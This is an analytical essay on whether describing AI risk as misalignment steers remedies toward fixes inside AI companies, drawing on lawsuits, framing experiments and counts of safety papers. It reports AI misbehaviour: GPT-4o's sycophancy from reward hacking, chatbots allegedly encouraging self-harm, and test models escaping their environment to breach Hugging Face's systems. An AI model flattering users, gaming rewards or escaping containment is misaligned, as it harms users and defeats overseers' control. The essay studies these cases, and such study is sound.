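# Does describing AI risk as misalignment steer remedies toward fixes inside AI companies?

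## What misalignment means, and what the charge against the framing says

In AI research, misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Alignment research tries to prevent this. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, describes its aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and notes that the field focuses more on a system's objectives than on its capabilities. For example, a chess program that loses is weak, while one that wins by overwriting the file that records the board is misaligned.

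People also use the word to explain why AI might be dangerous. Many researchers, companies and campaigners describe AI harm chiefly as a defect in the model's goals or behaviour, a description known here as the misalignment framing. Its critics think it has political effects, because people who hear that the model is defective will look to its maker for repairs and think less about laws, courts and regulators. Whether the critics are right depends on several questions of fact, which people on both sides tend to treat as one.

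### A model that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, in ways the company had not intended. Researchers call this tendency to please and agree with users "sycophancy".

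The trouble came from training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer shows it prompts, scores its responses with reward signals (such as ratings for being correct, helpful, safe or liked) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. This fits what Ji and colleagues call reward hacking, in which a model does well on a measure that is easy to collect but badly on what its trainers wanted.

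"Did not intend" is an unreliable test, though. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly, so people can claim after almost any bad outcome that they never intended it, and misalignment becomes an untestable catch-all explanation. He wants the target fixed beforehand. GPT-4o fails even by that stricter standard, because OpenAI had a written statement of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

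Researchers also disagree about what alignment should achieve. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) contrasts two aims. One is to prevent an AI takeover, where the concern is that a system is too capable. The other is good social judgement, where a system may simply be inept, for example by repeating the prejudices in its training data. Misalignment is not the only source of danger, and Ji and colleagues say in a footnote that misuse and negligence also contribute.

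Three kinds of alignment work come up often. In training on human feedback, people rate or compare a model's responses and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it responds as it does. Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. Ji and colleagues also count governance as part of alignment. They define governance as the practices governments, companies and third parties use to manage AI risk, so a licensing law and a training method belong to the same field. That broad definition would weaken the critics' complaint, but Großmann observes that people typically treat alignment as a property of an individual AI system.

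### The same harm, mended in-house or taken to court

The argument concerns a small group of companies called frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, known as frontier models. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok); DeepSeek is among the best known in China. Legislators need a more precise definition, and one recent bill sets thresholds in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives unveiled in July 2026, would cover companies with $500 million in AI revenue, for models trained with at least $100 million of computing power. These figures come from law professor Kate Klonick's essay *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), which is also one of the strongest recent statements of the critics' case.

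OpenAI itself fixed GPT-4o. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the problem, the company also promised to refine its training techniques. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch.

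All of this is an in-house technical fix, meaning a change that a developer decides on its own to make to its models, tests or safeguards. It was quick, but it depended wholly on the judgement of the people who had made the mistake. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company weighed that against good test scores and a small trial in which users seemed to like the new version, and went ahead. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call". Nobody outside the company had a say in the launch or the fix.

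An external constraint is a limit set or enforced by someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, court, insurer or treaty body. Families who blame ChatGPT for deaths have sought such limits in court. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their sixteen-year-old son Adam killed himself. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that the chatbot validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies causing the harm and says Adam misused the product. He started using ChatGPT in September 2024, months before the April update, so that update cannot be the whole explanation, but the alleged fault is the same kind as the one OpenAI described.

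As of December 2026, nobody knows what a court would do about it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that two earlier suits, over teenagers who died after long involvement with bots on Character.AI, ended in settlements on undisclosed terms, with no admission of liability.

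The best available example of an award comes from a social media case. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had built addictive products that harmed a young woman, and it awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than the posts on them, and some of the suits against OpenAI likewise call ChatGPT a defective product. The award is less than an hour of Meta's 2025 profit, which The Nation puts at roughly $165 million a day. The lawyers hope for more from the thousands of similar cases still pending.

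An award of that sort makes a bad design more expensive but leaves the company to work out what to change, so an external constraint that works usually leads to an in-house fix. A company can also cite an in-house fix in response to a lawsuit. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had coached her into giving up her medicine before a fatal seizure. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* reports the company's response that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. OpenAI had by then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The family's allegations remain unproven.

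Courts also depend on the companies for evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that victims can already sue under tort and contract law, but that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. OpenAI volunteered its account of the thumbs-up signal, which is the kind of evidence a plaintiff would want.

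### The charge

An essay in The Conversation made the charge most plainly, soon after OpenAI announced "superalignment", a plan to build an AI that would help align later, more powerful AIs. The essay argues that talk of alignment casts AI companies as guardians who protect the public from rogue machines, when these companies make the systems that may do harm. It adds that such talk leaves technologists to decide which risks count, which should be a matter for public debate and democratic institutions. The essay accepts that alignment research may be useful but objects to the framing.

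*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites two sharper versions of the charge. Dai complains that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise", and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that treating misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers evade accountability.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, classed it as a misalignment incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* defends that reading, arguing that the models pursued the task OpenAI had set them by means nobody wanted, which is how people who worry about misalignment had always expected it to look. Klonick sees the same incident as a company switching off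 its own safeguards and misconfiguring its own containment. In a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) similarly calls "going rogue" a way of explaining the failings of models that somebody should have set safe limits for.

Both descriptions can be true at once, since a model can do what nobody intended inside a badly built environment. Critics argue that the choice of description has consequences. Klonick makes the strong claim that the existential framing "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses". On this argument, if the fault lies in the model, its builders are the ones to fix it, so money, attention and law go to the companies' own engineers and away from limits that outsiders could impose.

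### Three claims that can come apart

That sentence about money, attention and law contains three separate claims, about research, rules and crowding out, and any of them could hold without the others. Companies could do nearly all alignment research in a country with severe liability law. Universities could do most of it under statutes that relied on companies to test their own systems. And legislators could neglect liability because they were busy with some other outside remedy, in which case crowding out would occur without benefiting in-house fixes.

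The research claim is that the misalignment framing draws research effort and money into frontier companies. If so, most alignment researchers should work at those companies or be funded by them, and their topics should lean toward whatever makes a model easier to sell. Concentration alone would prove little, because the companies own the models. Only OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o, for example, however people described the fault. A better test is to compare alignment with other research on AI harms. If companies do a much larger share of alignment work than of work on bias or privacy, the framing may be part of the reason. If the shares are similar, ownership of the models is enough to explain the concentration. Counts of safety papers by employer are relevant evidence, as is government and charity spending on alignment work outside the companies, which would count against the claim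 if it were large.

The rules claim is that the framing leads lawmakers to rely on measures the companies run. If that is right, we would expect statutes to tell a developer to write its own safety policy, run its own evaluations and report its own results, with few tests or thresholds set by a public body. We would also expect legislators who talk about rogue AI to write such provisions more often than legislators who talk about fraud or child safety. Passages in bills that follow the companies' own documents would strengthen the case.

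The AI Kill Switch Act is hard to classify. Its co-sponsor Ted Lieu defended it in misalignment terms, saying "Powerful AI systems can go rogue", yet the bill carries penalties of up to $20 million a day, which no developer imposes on itself. The bill would also have each company build its own means of shutting its systems down. Because a rule can be enforced from outside a company while requiring a fix inside it, anyone testing the claim has to score enforcement and content separately. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that no current policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government agency, about the Hugging Face breach. That fits the rules claim, but it fits equally well with a government that left AI alone through 2025 for other reasons.

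The crowding-out claim is that attention to misalignment displaces outside remedies. The evidence would mostly be remedies that never arrived, such as liability bills, audit requirements or competition cases that stalled while legislators discussed runaway machines, or that campaigners dropped once they took up misalignment. Such remedies can fail for many reasons, so this will be the hardest of the three claims to establish. Klonick does offer a mechanism. Regulatory schemes are hard to replace even when they work badly (her example is the rule that produced cookie notices on websites), so a wrong first choice can shut out better ones for years.

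But she fears that people will wrongly choose a kill switch, and a legally required kill switch is itself an external constraint. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and testing, security standards, and liability for harm to third parties. On her account, the framing favours one outside remedy over several others. This complaint is narrower than the usual charge, and it fits poorly with the idea that talk of misalignment steers people toward fixes inside AI companies.

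If outside remedies advanced while misalignment led the news, that would count against the claim that the misalignment framing crowds them out. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, less than three months after the company disclosed its part in the breach. Many of the accusations echo earlier ones against Meta, so the suits seem to owe little to anyone's view of misalignment. They are evidence that complaints of this kind can proceed alongside complaints about misalignment, but not that one helps the other. Blaming a particular system or its maker doesn't rule out regulation either. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) criticised a debate that looked only for individual culprits, but the remedies it found in that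 debate were technical fixes together with stronger regulation and liability.

The main reply to the charge is that safety advocates, the people and organisations most concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI, also demand outside limits, often stricter ones than their critics do. After the breach, Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes as an example of treating alignment as the cure, wants everyone to stop developing AI until someone solves the alignment problem.

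## How the description of a problem narrows the choice of remedy

Critics of the misalignment framing assume that the way people describe a harm affects which remedies they consider. Their argument is roughly that every harm has many causes, but a short description names one or two. On this view, people look for remedies close to those causes and leave the work to whoever controls them, which for a misaligned model is the developer. Voters and legislators can attend to only so much, so other remedies lose support without anyone having argued against them.

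Each step could fail. People might blame a model and still want a court to punish its maker, or they might have enough attention for both a technical fix and a new law. Writers on AI have mostly argued the point from examples. Psychologists have tested it in experiments, but mostly on climate policy.

### The last step before the harm

In 2019 AI policy specialists usually sorted risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Misalignment falls under accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers who think this way also concentrate on that step, by writing ethical guidelines, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing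 culpable individuals. Both men were affiliated with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and thanked OpenAI for institutional support, so the criticism came from inside the field.

They wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning the incentives and competition that surround AI. A structural risk would remain even if one actor behaved better. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country's missiles being able to survive a first strike. AI that is good at finding hidden missiles could take that security away. Leaders might then feel pressure to attack first in a crisis, even if every AI system worked as its makers intended and nobody misused one, so alignment research would not remove the danger.

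Structure can also lie behind something that looks like an ordinary malfunction. In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed someone. Commentators first blamed the brittle vision systems of such cars. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. (The two wrote before US investigators had published their final report, so their account of the motives is provisional.)

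Each explanation of the crash suggests different remedies:

| Explanation | Remedies | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| The vision system was too weak | More and better engineers; systems that are more robust and easier to interpret | Uber |
| Engineers made a reckless choice | Ethical guidelines, more caution, punishment | Uber, or a court |
| Career and market pressure rewarded the reckless choice | Regulation and legal liability that bind every competitor | Legislatures, agencies, courts |

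The example supports their argument, though partly because the first explanation was wrong. Uber could have spent years improving a vision system that had detected the victim in time. People found the better explanation by investigating further, which they can do whatever they call the event. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a crash caused by trading safety for performance as a structural risk, but adds that "accident risk" would describe it well too. People who have settled on "accident" may stop investigating once they find the faulty part.

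OpenAI's explanation of the flattering version of GPT-4o covered only the training signals and the launch tests. A structural account would also explain why the company trained the model on whether users liked its responses, and why it overrode its own testers. If the reason is commercial pressure, OpenAI's competitors face it too, and a better launch process at OpenAI would not reduce the pressure on them.

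Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a complement to the other two perspectives. They thought more and better engineers might have helped at Uber but would not have been enough. They also did not think outside remedies were easy. Regulators often lack money and competence, and no international authority can impose a sensible rule on rival states. They cited Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected America to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. A government in that position can understand the accident risk and still build the weapons.

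### Whether safety belongs to the model

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further. *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil), argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where it will be used.

Suppose a criminal asks a model for an email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks her to click on a link. The email is harmless, and thousands of offices send similar ones every day. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model never processes. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be elsewhere, in this case in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses,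 which have been improving for a couple of decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that misuse has a technical fix survives because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. Companies could establish that a model was safe and release it. Researchers could work on safety with technical methods they already know. Liability would be simple, since a company would pay only when its safety guarantee failed. Once people accept that misuse has no technical fix, they have to decide how to divide responsibility among the developer, the criminal and everyone in between, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has a good method for that.

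Convenience also affects which dangers companies look for. If a developer finds its model giving out dangerous information, it can retrain the model and avoid bad press. But if it builds the best hacking tool it can around the model, to see how much damage a criminal could do, it may discover a danger it can't prevent. It would then have to release the model knowing about the danger, which gives it a reason not to run the test. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

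The essay is mainly about misuse rather than misalignment, and it says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. It also accepts that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. The model-level view seems to work fairly well for GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI could recognise and remove the fault without knowing who each user was. But a model that encourages someone to stop taking a medicine may lack the facts that would show how dangerous this is. Surroundings matter even more for systems that act on their own, as Klonick argues about the Hugging Face breach.

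The essay only partly supports the critics of the misalignment framing. Among the consequences of the belief that safety is a property of the model, Narayanan and Kapoor list companies' heavy spending on red teaming, which fits the critics' account. But they also list two external constraints: campaigns by safety advocates to restrict open models (those anyone can download and run), and policymakers' search for an amount of training compute above which a model needs regulating. People who locate danger in the model may therefore ask for outside limits on models. The opposite belief can weaken such limits. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on the largest models, in 2024, he complained that it took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

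Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system around it or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements that rule out either level are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions themselves, the disagreement is partly about their title. The remaining question is how much safety work belongs at each level, and the answer probably differs for each harm. A developer can do more on its own about a harm that depends less on information unavailable to the model.

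### What the word "accident" implies

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the usual vocabulary for existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, is misleading. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he complains that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, when developers would have ignored a painfully obvious risk. In his view, developers who knew about a side effect in advance cannot call it an accident. He also objects that "misuse" makes a disaster sound like the work of a supervillain. He instead expects somewhat selfish people to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, and he compares the problem to climate change.

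Other researchers disputed this in the comments. Rohin Shah said that "accident" already implies blame when people use it about products. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would then think developers simply need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes added that President Carter's commission on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

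Krueger's worry holds despite these objections. People who blame a company may still conclude that it should change its behavior, which would leave its competitors under the same pressure. Krueger himself, however, came to support a strict outside limit on AI companies while working on alignment. He told Byrnes that countries and companies would find it easier to agree never to build human-level AI than to agree to wait until it was safe.

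### Experiments with mild and strong remedies

Nobody in that exchange had data on how readers understand these words. The closest experimental evidence comes from climate policy. In 2019, three researchers published six experiments testing whether offering people a mild remedy lowers their support for a strong one. The strong remedy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them. Under it, electricity companies would enrol customers in renewable plans unless they opted out.

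In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined themselves as policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In that group 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge, so support was lower even though people could have chosen both. A repeat with 800 people found drops of about 8 percentage points, which were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

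The researchers then tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. They gave about 800 new participants a version of the tax that stressed its costs. Adding the green energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, while adding an unrelated nudge about pension saving left it at 44%. So the nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem. In another experiment, with 1,208 people, 61% backed the tax when they considered it first and 43% when they considered the nudge first, but putting the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Across the environmental experiments, the average effect was fairly small, at 0.3 standard deviations.

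Two further results matter for the debate about AI. The team repeated the ordering test on 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, and support for the tax was still 17 points lower when the nudge came first. Experience of policymaking does not seem to protect people from the effect. In the last experiment, support for the tax recovered from 60% to 72% when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, and support for the nudge did not fall.

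An in-house technical fix resembles the nudge in some ways. It addresses the same harm as a law would, costs the public little, and often arrives first, as it did with GPT-4o. The recovery in the last experiment suggests that crowding out depends on people overrating the mild remedy. Safety advocates who keep saying that alignment research is far from finished may be helping to correct any overrating of in-house fixes.

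But the carbon tax would have cost the participants money, and the effect shrank when the researchers said that the revenue could reduce other taxes. Rules for frontier developers would have no noticeable cost for most voters, so voters have less reason to prefer a cheap alternative, though legislators who fear losing an industry may have more. The participants were also answering hypothetical questions about remedies. The researchers did not vary the description of the problem, and that description is what critics of the misalignment framing object to.

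*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlapped with the earlier one, came closer to that. In two experiments with 1,800 people, on climate change, retirement savings and public health, some participants read about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about taxes and mandates. The first group more often proposed policies aimed at individual behaviour and held individuals responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to give money to an organisation that educates individuals than to one seeking systemic reform. The donations are suggestive because one criticism about AI is that money goes to alignment research when it could go to campaigns for regulation.

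The experiment by Hagmann and colleagues still matches the AI debate only loosely. They found that responsibility moved from organisations to individuals, such as consumers. But a person who hears that OpenAI's model was misaligned and wants OpenAI to repair it is already holding an organisation responsible. Critics in the AI debate worry that responsibility moves from governments to companies, which the experiment did not measure.

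Two members of that team, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, had already made the wider argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). The paper uses "i-frame" for treating a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour and "s-frame" for treating it as a matter of the system in which individuals act. Chater and Loewenstein had long believed that cheap measures aimed at individuals could solve many pressing problems, but they came to think this was a mistake. The measures had produced disappointingly modest results and had led many behavioural scientists to see policy problems in individual terms. They also argue that companies opposed to regulation have long encouraged the individual view. This is the strongest parallel with the charge against AI companies, but it is an argument from the history of policy and does not show that AI companies do the same. One specialist with over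 a decade in applied behavioural science replied that the aim had been to build behavioural research into existing policies, never to replace taxes and rules.

Later experiments cast doubt on the effect itself. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia. Each participant rated ten climate policies. One group's list had eight policies on individual behaviour, another's had eight government measures, and a control group's had five of each. A second experiment showed about 625 members of the Australian public only individual measures, only government measures, or a science quiz. Regardless of what they had seen, participants continued to support government policies, gave the government more of the responsibility and saw little conflict between the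 two approaches.

Differences in method may explain part of this. In the carbon tax experiments, people decided on policies with a mild alternative on offer, whereas Ghasemi and colleagues had people rate a list and then asked about their views. Perhaps people drop a strong remedy mainly when they are choosing between policies and a milder one is available. That would make crowding out more likely in a legislature comparing bills than among newspaper readers. Method cannot explain everything, though, because *Costly Distractions* reported a shift after people had only read about a remedy. The earlier studies that Ghasemi and colleagues review also have mixed results. One researcher found that filling in a checklist of energy-saving habits made people less willing to raise carbon taxes. Another team found that recalling past green actions at first reduced support for a carbon tax, but that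 the effect reversed once people reflected on how those actions fitted their values. Crowding out seems to happen in some settings, but not reliably enough to assume it in a new field.

### Experiments with descriptions of AI risk

The best-known experiments on AI concern a related complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, dealt with its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than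 about catastrophe.

This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern, so that a rise in one worry must lower another. It is weaker evidence about remedies, because people can be equally worried about discrimination and deepfakes before and after reading about extinction, and still change their minds about whether a company or a court should deal with them. A headline about catastrophe may also leave the cause open and not mention misalignment. And a few headlines in a survey are a weak substitute for years of news coverage and lobbying.

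No published experiment appears to have described the same AI harm to one group as misalignment and to another in some other way, then compared which remedies they preferred. Researchers could easily run one. They could give everyone the same facts about GPT-4o, then tell one group that the model had learned the wrong goal, another that managers had overruled their testers, and a third that every company in the market trains its models to please. Participants would divide their support among retraining, independent audits, lawsuits and a licensing law. If the critics are right, the people who heard about the wrong goal will favour retraining and give less support to the other remedies. A fourth group could hear about the wrong goal and also be told that retraining often fails. This group would be useful because a similar correction was enough to restore support for the carbon tax.

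## Who does alignment research, and on what

The critics' claim about research is the easiest of their three to check, because published papers name their authors' employers. Several teams have counted safety papers since 2024. Their results partly support the critics, but also show a good deal of alignment work outside the companies.

### Universities publish more, but researchers cite the companies

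Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly the kind that produces text, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. The team used a language model to help identify papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts, and found 1,178, of which 795 came from universities and 383 from companies.

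Universities produced about two-thirds of the safety papers in the sample. The true share from outside the companies is probably larger, because the sample omits nonprofits, government institutes and all other universities. It also omits research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues saw some sign that publication by companies fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding research from competitors.

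Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Companies also led in citations across generative AI as a whole. After the team divided the credit for joint papers, the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, while the universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations. That is 78 citations per company paper against 22 per university paper. The real gap may be wider, since the data seem to lack OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Citations are a rough measure of influence, partly because people cite work on products they use, but they suggest that a few companies have a large influence on what other researchers study.

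The companies' most influential safety work is on alignment and testing, mostly of models before release, while research on bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with risky uses and side effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of these topics. The researchers call this severe neglect, but the figure for universities, which have no products to protect, was only 6%.

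Universities wrote a little over twice as many papers as companies overall, but they wrote 53 on misinformation and companies wrote 8. The gap was much smaller on accuracy, which covers coding errors and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), with 28 papers from universities and 24 from companies. A company that reduces hallucinations has a better product to sell. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural risks, a group that included sycophancy, the fault in GPT-4o. No university or company paper studied addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, which were the subject of the Character.AI lawsuits. These numbers are small and depend on keywords, so a few papers with unusual vocabulary could change them.

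Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology. They write that people who hold this ideology see the model itself as the source of danger, and so put speculative future disasters ahead of problems with products already on sale. This is very close to the critics' argument. As evidence, Strauss and colleagues point out that alignment and evaluation research share origins in writing on existential risk, and that OpenAI used to publish more about what happened after release. But counting papers cannot show motives, and they do not try to estimate how much each cause contributes.

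### What the conferences accept

In *Whose Safety?*, a broader study, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and used language models to classify each one from its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That year they overtook papers on AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which numbered 1,213.

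The number of ethics papers grew from 318, but their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences nearly tripled in size. The ethics share did fall to 4.2% at the machine learning and language conferences, where nearly all safety papers appear. That decline is the only support here for the claim that safety research displaced ethics research.

Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers, and all three concern the model rather than the people who use it. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. Ethics researchers use evidence from deployed systems more often, but still in fewer than 5% of papers. The gap is much wider in the abstracts, where about 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers.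 Silva and Oduro, who are chiefly concerned with racism, found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities.

Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with scheming and deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or "control" (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned). This counts against critics' view that fear of rogue AI sets the research agenda, since that fear should have produced more such papers. Conferences are a partial record, though, because companies publish much of their work on their own websites.

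The definition of safety also shaped the results. Silva and Oduro deliberately took a narrow one from the companies' own safety frameworks, the written policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards. It covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and under it most work on biased language models counts as ethics. Safety research defined this way will naturally look centred on models. Silva and Oduro concede that the split between safety and race research is partly "true by construction", so they also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. Their data do not record the authors' employers, so they cannot show whether companies or universities drove the growth.

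Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from the two fields and found that about 83% of co-author links were within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. This separation makes it hard to say what safety research displaces. An interpretability researcher might otherwise have worked on making models more powerful, and might never have considered studying discrimination.

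### Why companies have the advantage

Alignment research is concentrated in AI companies largely because changing how a frontier model behaves usually requires its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and enough computing power to train it further. Companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same paper reports that the US government's budget for non-defence academic research on AI was once $1.5 billion, the amount Google was spending on DeepMind alone. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) adds data and skilled staff to the companies' advantages, and cites earlier research on the movement of talent from universities into industry.

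The companies also hold the records after release. Strauss and colleagues list user conversations, incident reports and internal test results among the things outsiders can't see. Some of these would help a plaintiff, so a company has a reason to keep them private. Bias is easier to study from outside, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same question with different names in it and compare the responses.

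Companies seem to do a larger share of alignment research than of bias research, as the critics would predict. But they would do so even if nobody had ever used the word "misalignment", because outsiders can study bias with a web browser but need a company's permission for much alignment research. This difference in access weakens the best test of the critics' claim about research.

Companies also choose among alignment topics. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then asked how work on each topic might improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulation and make its systems more useful.

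The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving human feedback. Companies have good reasons to favor this work, since training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots far more pleasant to use. Interpretability came second with 19 papers, followed by making systems reliable on unusual inputs (10) and safety evaluations (9). Delaney and colleagues noticed a mixed motive for evaluations, because regulators were beginning to ask for them and a company that designs the tests can make them convenient for itself or easy to pass.

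The topics with the fewest papers were those that offer a company little or could embarrass it. Only one paper built "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive in order to study deception. Such work might alarm the public and encourage regulation. It might also help plaintiffs, because a company that knows how its products can go wrong is easier to sue for negligence. No paper was mainly about accidents between several AI systems, where it would be hard to say who was to blame. Delaney and colleagues concluded that research on some of these topics would progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. If this explanation is right, liability law can discourage a company from looking for faults, a drawback its supporters should take seriously.

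A method is also at a disadvantage if it makes the product worse. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, often some performance. Several popular methods, including training on human feedback, fit easily into the way companies already build models. Methods that need a different kind of system, such as one that only explains and predicts and never acts, would require companies to change much more.

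### When safety research is product research

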